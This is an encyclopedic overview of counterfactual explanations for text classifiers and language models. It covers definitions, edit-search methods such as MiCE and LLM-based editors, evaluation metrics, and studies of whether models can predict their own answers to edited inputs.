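# Counterfactual explanations of language models, and their use in training and testing explainers

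## What a counterfactual explanation of a language model is

A counterfactual explanation of a model's answer states what would have had to be different for the model to give another answer. The model may be a text classifier, which assigns a text to one of a few classes, or a language model, which writes its answer piece by piece. Both compute their answers from millions or billions of learned numbers, and no one can find a reason by looking at those numbers. A counterfactual explanation instead describes how the answer depends on something people can change, usually the input text. The target model is the model whose behaviour someone wants to explain. The explainer is what produces the explanation, and it can be an algorithm, a second model, or the target model itself.

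### Three explanations of one answer

*CEBaB* (Abraham and colleagues, 2022) collected restaurant reviews for research on explanation, including "The food was average, but the service was terrible." Imagine a classifier that sorts reviews into negative, neutral and positive, and labels this one negative. Imagine also a question-answering model that reads the passage "The library opened in 1924. A fire closed it in 1951, and it reopened in 1958" and answers the question "When did the library reopen?" with "1958". The table lists three explanations that an explainer might give for each answer.

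| Kind of explanation | Review, labelled negative | Question, answered "1958" |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight of important words | "terrible" | "reopened", "1958" |
| Free-text reason | The reviewer complains about the service. | The passage gives 1958 as the year of reopening. |
| Counterfactual explanation | With "above average" in place of "average", the label would be neutral. | With "The city repainted it in 1970" at the end of the passage, the answer would be "1970". |

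A highlight shows which words influenced the label most, but El Zini and Awad (2022), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, point out three limits. It doesn't show which other label the model could easily have given. It can mark only words that are present, although a missing word may have made the difference, as "above" did here. It also doesn't separate a word's grammar from its meaning. In their example, the highlight falls on "slow", and the user cannot tell whether the meaning of the adjective or the structure of the sentence drove the label. A counterfactual explanation shows another label and can add missing words. It helps with the third problem only if someone chooses the edit carefully. Replacing "slow" with "quick" keeps the grammar and changes the meaning, while deleting "slow" changes both.

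The free-text reason is the easiest of the three to read, and in the library example it is true of the passage. But both it and the highlight would fit two very different models equally well, one that connects the reopening with its date and one that copies the last year it finds. The sentence about repainting separates the two models. However, it covers only one change to one passage, so the reader has to work out the general pattern from several such cases.

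### Why this answer rather than that one

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that people who request an explanation are generally asking why P happened instead of Q, even when they leave Q unspoken. P is the fact and Q the foil. The explanation can change with the foil: mediocre food may explain why a review is negative rather than neutral, while terrible service may explain why the same review is negative rather than positive.

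*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) illustrates the point with an image classifier that labels a picture as a crow. An explainer asked for the reasons might list the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Most of that list doesn't help someone who wants to know why the label was not "magpie", because magpies have beaks and feathers too. The relevant difference is the magpie's white colouring. Miller takes the underlying rule from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who named it the Difference Condition. Under this rule, someone explaining why P happened rather than Q must name something that helped cause P and that had no counterpart in the events leading up to Q's failure to happen.

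The philosopher Dennis Temple objected that contrast adds nothing, arguing that "Why P rather than Q?" is just an ordinary question about a longer fact, "Why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that answering the longer question takes more information than the asker wants. A full explanation of why a barn burned down and did not stay standing would include the oxygen in the air and the dry hay as well as a dropped cigarette. The asker wants to know about the cigarette, since other barns have oxygen and dry hay and do not burn. Lipton's reply is especially strong for neural networks, where a full causal explanation would include every number in the computation.

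Contrastive and counterfactual explanations overlap but are not the same. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes a counterfactual explanation as one that looks for a minimal change to the input that leads to another outcome, and a contrastive explanation as one that clarifies how two outcomes differ. For example, "Neutral reviews rarely contain a word as strong as 'terrible'" is contrastive but not counterfactual, because it proposes no edit. The distinction is clear when there are many classes but less clear when there are two, because any change of outcome then leads to the only other class. El Zini and Awad, who work on sentiment, use the terms interchangeably.

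### The closest input with another outcome

The definition that most later work builds on comes from law and ethics as much as from computer science. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted people to understand and contest automated decisions without having to understand the software. Their example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that, with £45,000, the lender would have approved the loan. In general form, the explanation names some variables and their actual values, and then other values at which the output would have changed while all remaining variables stayed as they were. The ideal explanation describes the "closest possible world" with the other outcome. To find it, they solve

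$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x_i,x')$$

Here $x_i$ is the original input, $x'$ the candidate replacement, $f_w$ the model with weights $w$, and $y'$ the target output. The squared term grows as the model's output on $x'$ gets further from $y'$, and $d$ grows as $x'$ gets further from $x_i$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the squared term counts relative to $d$. In practice, one solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. This search varies the input and holds the weights fixed, the reverse of training.

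The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of $d$. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. They then searched for changes to each of five students' data that would produce an average prediction. When they measured distance by plain squared differences and restricted race to its two possible values, the results included grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. A better distance adds up the absolute changes after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature varies across the data. With this distance, the search changed all five exam scores but none of the grade-point averages. It also changed race to white for the two black students.

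That last result is evidence that the network's predictions for those two students depended on race. Race stayed the same for the three white students, but their predictions may also have depended on it, because a counterfactual explanation describes only some of the dependencies behind a decision. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

Text needs a different notion of distance, since words have no natural scale. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, state the problem as

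$$\arg\min_{c}\ \mathrm{dist}(x,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(c)=y'$$

where $x$ is the original text and $c$ the edited one. The distance is often a count of the words that someone must insert, delete or replace. For question answering, the edit may fall on the passage, the question or both. A changed version of an input on which someone runs the target model, to see whether its answer changes, is a counterfactual input, and the smallest change that succeeds is a minimal edit. The flip rate is the share of edited texts on which the model's answer changes to the intended one. The idea of explaining text classifiers by edits predates Wachter and colleagues, who credit David Martens and Foster Provost with a method that removed words from web pages until a classifier no longer marked them as adult content.

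The same search can also produce an adversarial example, which is an input with a small alteration that makes a classifier go wrong. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name". They warn that in image recognition, alterations people can barely see change the label, apparently because the altered picture lies just outside the space of real images. A useful counterfactual therefore has to be possible as well as close. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two more firmly, saying that a counterfactual should ideally change people's judgement along with the model's, whereas an adversarial example changes only the model's. The edit to the restaurant review meets that standard, since a majority of the five crowdworkers who rated each version gave two stars to the original and three to the version with "above average". The sentence about repainting the library does not,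 because 1958 remains the right answer. But the library edit shows more about what the target model depends on, because it exposes a mistake.

### Intervention and counterfactual

In the theory of causation "counterfactual" has a stricter sense. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels:

- Association, $P(y\mid x)$: how likely is $y$, given that one has seen $x$?
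- Intervention, $P(y\mid do(x))$: how likely is $y$ if someone sets $X$ to $x$?
- Counterfactual, $P(y_x\mid x',y')$: how likely is it that $Y$ would have been $y$ had $X$ been $x$, given that in fact $X$ was $x'$ and $Y$ was $y'$?

"Will aspirin cure my headache?" is a question about an intervention, and researchers can answer it for patients in general with a randomised trial. "Did the aspirin stop my headache?" is a counterfactual question. A trial cannot settle it, because nobody can observe how the same headache would have gone without the aspirin.

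This problem does not arise with a deterministic classifier. It returns the same label for the same text every time, and the first run leaves it unchanged, so the experimenter, unlike the doctor, can test the same subject both with and without the treatment. If the classifier labels the "above average" version neutral, then neutral is exactly what it would have returned for that edited text. But the label might be different for the review that the same diner would have written after a better meal, since the diner might have chosen other words throughout. For this reason, *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes edited reviews of this kind as approximate counterfactuals.

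Many language models, however, sample their output at random. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), turns the scores into probabilities and samples one token. Suppose such a model answers "yes" in 70 of 100 runs on a prompt, and in 40 of 100 after an edit. The edit lowered the rate of "yes" by 30 percentage points, but we can't tell whether any particular "yes" would have changed. Perhaps 30 of the 70 would have turned into "no" and all the other answers would have stayed the same. The results are equally consistent with 60 turning into "no" while all 30 of the original "no" answers turned into "yes".

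Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, complain that research on language models often blurs this difference: intervening on a model yields fresh samples, whereas a true counterfactual keeps the chance events of the original run. Their remedy is to separate the chance from the computation. They rewrite the sampling step as

$$w_t=\arg\max_{w}\bigl[\ell(w;\,w_{<t})+U_t(w)\bigr]$$

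where $\ell$ is the model's score for token $w$ after the preceding text $w_{<t}$, and each $U_t(w)$ is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution. This produces each token with the same probability as ordinary sampling, yet once the numbers $U$ are fixed the whole text follows. Given a text that the model has already written, one can infer noise values that would have led to it, alter the model, and run it again with the same noise.

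The method assumes a particular sampling mechanism. Other mechanisms would yield the same probabilities under every intervention but different counterfactuals for individual runs, so we cannot tell from the data which one is right. Ravfogel and colleagues defend theirs on the grounds that it is simple and that similar models have long been used in research on human choice. Experimenters do not need this assumption if they compare rates, or if they make the model take the highest-scoring token at every step, which makes it a deterministic function again.

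### Words, concepts and representations

An experimenter can intervene on a language model in three places. The simplest is the input text, as in the edits above. The reader can see exactly what changed, but may not know which aspect of the change affected the output.

A counterfactual can also change a concept, meaning a property that people can name, such as the quality of the food in a review. *CEBaB* started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and had annotators edit them to change specific concepts, for instance by making a negative opinion of the food positive or by removing any opinion of the service. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Comparing a model's outputs on many pairs of original and edited reviews supports a conclusion about the effect of food quality in general, which a single word swap cannot do. It is hard to change one concept without changing others.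 One annotator, asked to make the ambiance negative, wrote "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!", and two of the five crowdworkers who labelled the sentence could not tell what it implied about ambiance.

Finally, an experimenter can change the representation instead of the text. A representation is the vector of numbers that encodes a word or text at a given layer of the model. Researchers usually work from the hypothesis that a concept such as gender or grammatical number occupies certain directions in the space of these vectors, so that projecting a vector onto the remaining directions deletes the concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) uses this approach on the *CEBaB* reviews. It adds to each review a prompt that leads the model to continue with a favourable or unfavourable adjective for one concept, then uses the vector at the end of the prompt to find the directions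 for that concept. This kind of intervention changes the model's internal computation directly, which editing the text cannot do. But the altered vector may not correspond to any possible text, and the change may affect more than the intended concept. When Ravfogel and colleagues tested common interventions on models including GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, those aimed at gender also altered unrelated continuations.

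### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's answer. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome in this case.

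An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In another thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. For much the same reason, they argue, no one can collect a set of faithful explanations to train on. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, rather than applying a yes-or-no standard, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find an input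 on which it fails.

A model's answer to an edited input can be measured, unlike its true reasons, so it can be used to test explanations and to train a model to give better ones. For example, the explanation "The reviewer complains about the service" implies that a review with the same food and good service would get a more favorable label. Anyone with access to the classifier can write that review and run it. If the label is still negative, the explanation has failed a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how sensible it sounded. The same runs can supply training data, since each one records what the target model did. An explainer can learn to predict those records, or be rewarded when its explanations enable someone else to predict them.

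The runs measure a consequence of faithfulness, which is that the explainer correctly predicts the model's answers to the edited inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that many tests in the literature rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that assumption is false, an explainer could predict every answer correctly and still misdescribe how the model reached it. A wrong prediction is therefore stronger evidence against an explanation than a correct one is for it.

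## Editing a text until the model changes its answer

An explainer that explains a label by an edit must first find an edit that changes the label, and there are too many possible edits to try them all. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a film review of 230 tokens has nearly seven million variants that differ in one token and more than 20 trillion that differ in two. Most of these variants are nonsense or keep the old label. A practical method therefore needs a good guess about where to edit and what to write there.

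### MiCE: hide, refill and search

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) uses one neural network to edit the text and another to classify it. The classifier, called the target model, is built on the pretrained language model RoBERTa-large and stays fixed. The editor is T5-base, a pretrained model that can fill gaps in text. MiCE hides part of the input, uses the editor to fill the gaps with words that suit another label, and runs the target model on the result.

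Without further training, T5 fills a gap with words that fit the surrounding text, so in a positive review it usually adds more positive words. The first stage therefore trains the editor to follow a label. Ross and colleagues take the texts on which they trained the target model, hide between 20% and 55% of the tokens in each, put the label in front, and train the editor to restore the hidden words. Given a positive label and "The acting was ___", it might learn to write "superb". The label can be the correct one from the dataset or, for users who have no labelled data, the target model's own prediction.

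The gaps should fall on words that matter to the label. To find them, MiCE computes for each token $i$

$$g_i=\left\lVert \frac{\partial s_y(x)}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert_1$$

where $s_y(x)$ is the target model's raw score for label $y$ on the text $x$, and $e_i$ is the vector that represents token $i$ at the model's input. The gradient measures how quickly the score would change if each number in that vector changed slightly, and the norm adds up the absolute values. MiCE hides the tokens with the largest $g_i$.

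The second stage of MiCE, the method of Ross and colleagues, produces the explanation. It takes the label that the target model ranked second, puts it in front of the text, hides the tokens with the largest gradients, and has the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways. MiCE has to hide enough tokens for a filling to change the label, but not so many that the result is a different text. It chooses the share to hide by a four-step binary search between 0% and 55%, hiding less after a success and more after a failure. If no edit has changed the label by then, it keeps the three that came closest and edits them again, for at most three rounds.

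One MiCE example comes from RACE, a collection of multiple-choice reading questions. In the story, George takes his friend Mark up in a small plane and does tricks. Back on the ground, Mark thanks him for "those two trips" and explains that he means his first and his last. The question is how many times Mark went up in the plane. The right answer is "only once", but the target model chose "twice". To change the answer to "only once", MiCE rewrote the closing dialogue and left the account of the flight alone. "Two trips" became "two tricks", and the joke about a first and last trip became a remark about a single trip. The target model then answered "only once". The edit suggests that the model had taken the joke literally, though a developer would need to test more stories to find out whether it generally misses jokes.

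The table gives results on three test sets for an editor trained on the target model's own predictions. Edit size is the number of changed words divided by the number of words in the original. Fluency compares how predictable the edited and original texts are to a language model, and 1.0 means equally predictable.

| Task | Target model's accuracy | Flip rate | Edit size | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
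| IMDB film reviews, 2 classes | 95.9% | 100% | 17.3% | 0.981 |
| Newsgroup posts, 6 topics | 85.3% | 99.2% | 26.1% | 0.968 |
| RACE, multiple choice | 84% | 91.5% | 33.1% | 0.981 |

RACE, the reading task, is the hardest for MiCE, which fails on about one question in twelve and changes a third of the words when it succeeds. Training the editor on correct labels raises the flip rate to 94.5% but does not make the edits smaller.

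A high flip rate is a weak result by itself, because a search that can rewrite half a review will nearly always change its label. When Ross and colleagues skipped the first stage and used T5 unmodified, the flip rate on film reviews was still 99.5%, but the edits covered 36.0% of the words instead of 17.3%. Choosing the gaps by gradient also matters, especially on RACE, where random gaps lowered the flip rate to 79.9% and raised the edit size to 44.0%.

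Small edits can expose a flaw in the target model. One reviewer praised a war film's characters and "outstanding acting abilities" and gave it 7/10. MiCE changed only the rating, to 4/10, and the label switched to negative. Ross and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 902 reviews with very small edits. The tokens that MiCE removed most disproportionately included "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" when the new label was negative, and "4/10" ranked first when it was positive. The classifier had learned to rely on the score at the end of a review, and may ignore the rest of the text when a score is present.

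### Measuring the quality of an edit

The edit size in the table is a normalised Levenshtein distance. Changing "average" to "above average" in the nine-word restaurant review inserts one word, so the distance is 1/9, or 0.11. Some papers report similarity as one minus a normalised distance. Others turn both texts into vectors with a sentence encoder and measure the angle between them, which scores paraphrases as similar. Perfect similarity is not the goal on either scale, because changing the label usually requires changing the meaning.

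For fluency, many studies use perplexity. A language model reads the $n$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ of the edited text and assigns each one a probability given the tokens before it:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i})\Bigr)$$

A perplexity of 100 means the model was on average as uncertain as if choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Researchers use low perplexity as a proxy for closeness to real text. They differ on whether the flip rate should count any change of label or only a change to the intended one, which makes results hard to compare when there are more than two classes.

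In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) applied three such measures to five methods. They tested the methods on versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, trained for two tasks. In SST-2, the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and in QNLI, it judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They drew 1,000 examples from each.

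HotFlip, originally a way to attack classifiers, uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, whether or not they make sense in context. CLOSS is similar but considers only replacements that are plausible in context according to a language model. Polyjuice is a small language model, GPT-2, trained on sentences paired with altered versions, and it takes instructions such as "negation". FIZLE prompts a large language model, here GPT-4-Turbo, to edit the text. In a "guided" version, it first prompts the model to name the important words.

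| Method | SST-2: flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity | QNLI: flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, plain | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

On the film reviews, no method comes first on more than one measure. HotFlip stays closest to the original but has by far the highest perplexity. Polyjuice writes the most natural sentences, partly because it rewrites so much, but about two thirds of them leave the label unchanged. On QNLI, CLOSS has the highest flip rate and the highest similarity, while prompted GPT-4-Turbo's flip rate drops by half or more. McAleese and Keane suggest that for such a task, it isn't always possible to tell which tokens matter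 without access to the gradients.

These measures don't test whether a person would also judge the edited text differently. A method that changes 99% of QNLI labels while barely changing the text may be finding adversarial examples, which would score just as well as edits that also change a person's judgment.

Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2023), in *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box*, asked whether generative methods justify their complexity. Some of the methods they compared remove or replace words. Others encode the whole text as a vector, alter the vector and decode it into new text. The tasks were to detect fake headlines, spam messages and negative film reviews. They built three kinds of classifier for each task and tried to explain 100 texts per classifier.

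On the reviews, with a BERT-type classifier, the word-removal method of Martens and Provost had a flip rate of 98%. Delaunay and colleagues' own two replacement methods reached 90% and 92%. Growing Net replaces words with synonyms, antonyms and related words from WordNet, a hand-built lexical database, while Growing Language replaces them with words that have similar vectors. Among the generative methods, xSPELLS reached 91%, cfGAN 48% and Polyjuice 29%. Spam was the exception, with xSPELLS reaching 91%, Growing Net 84% and word removal 56%.

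The methods' outputs differ more than their flip rates. For "This is one of Polanski's best films", Growing Language returned "This is one of Polanski's worst films", while cfGAN returned "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence' s all". A small change to a vector can replace most of the words when the decoder turns it back into text, and such an edit tells a reader nothing about what drove the label. Yet cfGAN had the best average score of all six methods on the study's automatic measure of plausibility, the loss of a GPT model. This is a reason to distrust such scores unless someone also reads the texts.

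Delaunay and colleagues conclude that simple replacement is often enough, but they tested it on texts averaging about 12 to 21 words and on tasks in which one word can decide the label. They also left out MiCE because it requires so much computation. MiCE takes about 15 seconds to edit an average film review, and every round after the first requires 180 fillings and 180 runs of the target model. On most of their tasks, Growing Net took a second or two for the simpler classifiers and 7 to 11 seconds for the BERT-type one.

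### Editing questions and passages

Replacing "best" with "worst" works for sentiment because the labels are opposites, but in question answering, an answer such as "1958" has no opposite. An explainer also has to choose whether to edit the passage, the question or both.

An edit may change the right answer as well as the model's, so the experimenter has to know the right answer to every edited input to interpret the result. In the passage about the library that reopened in 1958, replacing 1958 with 1963 changes the right answer to 1963, and a model that still answers "1958" is not relying on the passage. Asking instead when the library first opened changes the right answer to 1924, and a model that still answers "1958" has overlooked the change in the question. The sentence about repainting doesn't change the right answer.

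*COFFEQA* (2026) makes training examples by editing the passage and keeping the question. GPT-4o-mini first classifies the original answer as a person, place, organisation, date or number. It then proposes another answer of the same type and edits the passage as little as possible to support it, changing related references to match. The right answer to each new example is known in advance, but the method can't handle answers outside those five types.

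Editing the question is harder, because a sensible change often requires knowledge of the subject. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney, 2021) gives the example "Who is the captain of the Richmond Football Club?" To change this to a question about the club's women's team, an editor has to know that the team exists. A careless edit such as "Who captained the club in 2050?" has no answer. The paper's method finds the new answer first and then writes the question, in three steps.

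1. Retrieve. A question-answering system called REALM searches Wikipedia for passages relevant to the original question and extracts a possible answer from each. The method keeps the passages with wrong answers. For the Richmond question, whose correct answer was Trent Cotchin, these include Jeff Hogg and Steve Morris.
2. Generate. A T5 model, trained to write questions from passages with a marked answer, writes 15 questions for each new pair. Hogg's passage leads to "Who captained the team in 1994", and Morris's to a question about the captain of the reserve team.
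3. Filter. Six question-answering models try each new question, and the method keeps it if at least five give the intended answer. From what remains it selects the question that differs from the original by the fewest words.

The near misses in the first step supply the background knowledge. Nobody has to specify beforehand that football clubs have reserve teams or that captains change over the years, because the search returns passages in which these differences matter. Paranjape and colleagues read 100 of the generated questions and found 96 of them fluent. But in about 30% of the examples, the passage did not answer the question or the answer was wrong, and filtering reduced this only to 25%. The six filtering models all learned from the same data, so they may well make the same mistakes.

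The method never consults the model that someone wants to explain, so its output is a set of counterfactual inputs. Running a target model on them shows whether its answers follow the changes in the questions. Paranjape and colleagues measure this as pairwise consistency,

$$\mathbb{C}=P\bigl(f(q',c')=a'\mid f(q,c)=a\bigr)$$

where $q$, $c$ and $a$ are the original question, passage and right answer, and $q'$, $c'$ and $a'$ the new ones. It is the share of new questions that the model $f$ answers correctly, among those whose originals it answered correctly. They trained a T5 model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and tested it on 2,000 pairs that they had checked by hand. Consistency was 64.7% when the new question was about a different thing, such as the reserve team in place of the club, and 52.9% when it asked something else about the same thing. So even after a correct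 answer, the model often failed on a closely related question.

Adding generated examples to the training data raised these figures to 76.2% and 66.1%. Some of that gain may come from familiarity, since the same method produced the test pairs. On three sets of pairs from other sources, consistency rose by only 1 to 4 percentage points. Accuracy on biomedical questions rose from 35.9% to 42.9%, but accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 70.9% to 70.2%.

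*CATfOOD* (2023) keeps this procedure but prompts large language models to write the new question and answer, with one worked example in the prompt and up to three attempts. More than 90% of the questions were fluent, which is no improvement on T5, whose questions were already 96% fluent.

### Large language models as editors

A large language model can also do the whole job of MiCE's editor without special training, if instructed to change the text's label with as few edits as possible. In an early test, *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found this approach promising for most tasks but weak for complex ones such as relation extraction, which means identifying how two things named in a sentence are related. The paper attributes the weakness partly to the models' limited skill at the task itself.

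Another obstacle is that a prompted editor has no information about how the target model will respond. It can write a review that people would call negative, but the target model's label may depend on something else, such as the rating at the end. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) gives the editor feedback by running the target model, again a BERT classifier, after each edit. If the label has not changed to the intended one, the editor tries again with added information, which may be the target model's confidence in its label, a list of the words that influenced the label most, or the editor's own written critique of the failed edit. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds or at the first success, since further rounds can undo an edit that already works.

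With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor, written critiques as feedback raised the flip rate on film reviews from 92.4% for a single plain prompt to 99.6%. On news articles, each labeled with one of four topics, the rate rose from 41.6% to 90.0%, but similarity to the original article, measured with a sentence encoder, fell from 0.71 to 0.53. Turning a sports report into a business report requires changing more than a few words, and a rewrite that large reveals little about which words the classifier had relied on.

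The third task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the editor could change only the first sentence, the flip rate rose from 40.2% to 56.6%, so the method still failed on 43.4% of examples.

### Asking a model to change its own answer

A target model that is a large language model can act as its own explainer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) studies this approach, which is attractive because it needs no gradients or search. The experimenter asks the model to edit the input so that its answer would change, then gives it the edited input in a new conversation and checks the answer. The new conversation is essential because a model that can see its earlier answer and the request to change it may give the new answer only because it was requested.

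It is easy to check that an edit changes a model's answer, but much harder to check that no smaller edit would, because nobody can list every smaller edit to an ordinary text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by using inputs so simple that they can try them all. In one task, the model uses a person's age and level of education to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 possible people. In a second task, the model uses a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether it costs more than $1.5 million, with 1,600 possible houses. In a third, it predicts heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, with 1,936 possible patients.

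Mayne and colleagues turned every case into a sentence and recorded the model's prediction. This gives a complete map of its answers, including the decision boundary, where they switch. For any case $z$ they could therefore look up $z_M$, the closest case with the other answer. If the model proposed $z'$ as its counterfactual, they computed the excess distance

$$ED=d(z,z')-d(z,z_M)$$

where $d$ averages the differences between two cases over all features, after scaling each feature by its range. An excess of 0 means that the model found the smallest possible change, and 1 is the distance from one extreme of the dataset to the other. They averaged this over the counterfactuals that did change the answer.

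They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, with two kinds of request. When they asked only for a counterfactual, the edits nearly always changed the model's answer but were far larger than necessary. The counterfactuals from o3 changed its answer every time on all three tasks, with mean excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. In 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Anyone would expect such a house to cost more than $1.5 million, so the example reveals almost nothing about how large a house must be before o3 changes its answer.

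When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models overcorrected, often making edits too small to change the answer. On the income task, the average share of edits that changed the answer fell from 97.1% to 36.3%. The successful edits were very close to minimal, with excess distances of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3, mainly because they came from cases already near the boundary. Across all tasks, the models found the exact minimal edit 14.9% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the open request. The highest rate for any model on any task was 31.5%.

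An edit that fails to change the model's answer is worse for someone relying on the explanation than an edit that is larger than necessary. Suppose a clinician asks why a model rates a patient as high-risk, and the model generates the explanation that it would have rated the patient as low-risk at a blood pressure of 110. If it would still rate the patient as high-risk at 110, the clinician now has a false belief about the model.

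Mayne and colleagues tested whether the edits failed because the model's decision boundary was unstable, which could make the task impossible. They reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic could explain some failures by the weaker models, which picked the closest of four houses only 58% to 72% of the time, but o3 was right in all 1,000 trials. The remaining explanation is that the models do not predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared distances correctly but treated the boundary as belonging to some other system, and never considered what its own answer would be for the edited house. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its behaviour in another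 conversation, which leaves open whether training for that purpose would help.

More recently, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reported more favourable results. It tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and natural language inference. Each model labelled a text, edited it to change its own label, and then labelled the edited text. The flip rate, or how often the label changed, correlated strongly with model size (0.87) and rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence for the label.

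Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, and the difference between the tasks may explain why. A model that can write a clearly negative review will probably change its own label and that of any other competent classifier, which takes skill with film reviews but no self-knowledge. But the exact income a model assigns to a 40-year-old with a given degree is specific to that model. Kalyvas and colleagues read their result as evidence that larger models are better at identifying what drives their predictions. Running each model's edited texts on the other nine would help test this interpretation, because self-knowledge should make the edits flip the model's own labels more often than those of equally good classifiers.

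Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to first name the words behind its label and then edit those words. This made the edits smaller and closer to human judgements of the evidence, but the edits changed the model's answer less often. The less faithful explanations would therefore have scored higher in an evaluation that considered only the size of the edits and how sensible they looked.

### Several edits may work, and one edit may change several things

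More than one minimal edit can usually change the answer. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative only if it contains at least two complaints. If a review complains about just the food and the service, removing either complaint changes the label. Two explainers may then give different but correct explanations, one citing the food and the other the service.

Ross and colleagues found this in practice with 76 film reviews. People had edited each review to reverse its meaning, and each edit had also changed the target model's label. MiCE changed the label on all 76 too, with edits of similar size (17.9% of the words, against 14.9% for people). But MiCE changed only 29.8% of the original tokens that people had changed. Some difference was expected, because the human editors were trying to change what the review said, but both sets of edits changed the target model's label.

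Which edit a user sees depends partly on the explainer. MiCE favours words with large gradients, while Growing Net returns the successful edit whose words are most closely related in WordNet to the originals. Neither choice reflects a ranking of reasons inside the target model. Changing the rating from 7/10 to 4/10 was enough to reverse the label, but this doesn't show that the praise had no influence. Testing that would require keeping the 7/10 and rewriting the praise.

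A single edit can also change more than intended. In another example by Ross and colleagues, a letter tells Ann that the writer will "meet you at the train station. Our town is small". The target model is asked how Ann will travel and answers "by train". MiCE changes the passage to "meet you at your home on foot. Our house is small", and the answer becomes "on foot". Ross and colleagues attribute the new answer to the changed meeting place and the walk. But the edit also inserts the exact words of the new answer, so a model that only matches phrases would have given it too. The change from "town" to "house" may have had no effect. People who edit restaurant reviews to change a single concept face a similar problem. Deleting words creates a different one, because the gaps may leave a text unlike anything the model saw in training.

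One can test the parts of an edit by restoring the original words piece by piece and running the target model each time. Ross and colleagues describe a strict standard under which an edit is minimal only if no part of it would change the model's answer on its own. For an edit with five separate changes, this means ruling out 30 smaller combinations. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE's search requires too much computation to guarantee that its edits meet this standard.

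## Measuring how much a concept affects a classifier: Goyal et al. (2019)

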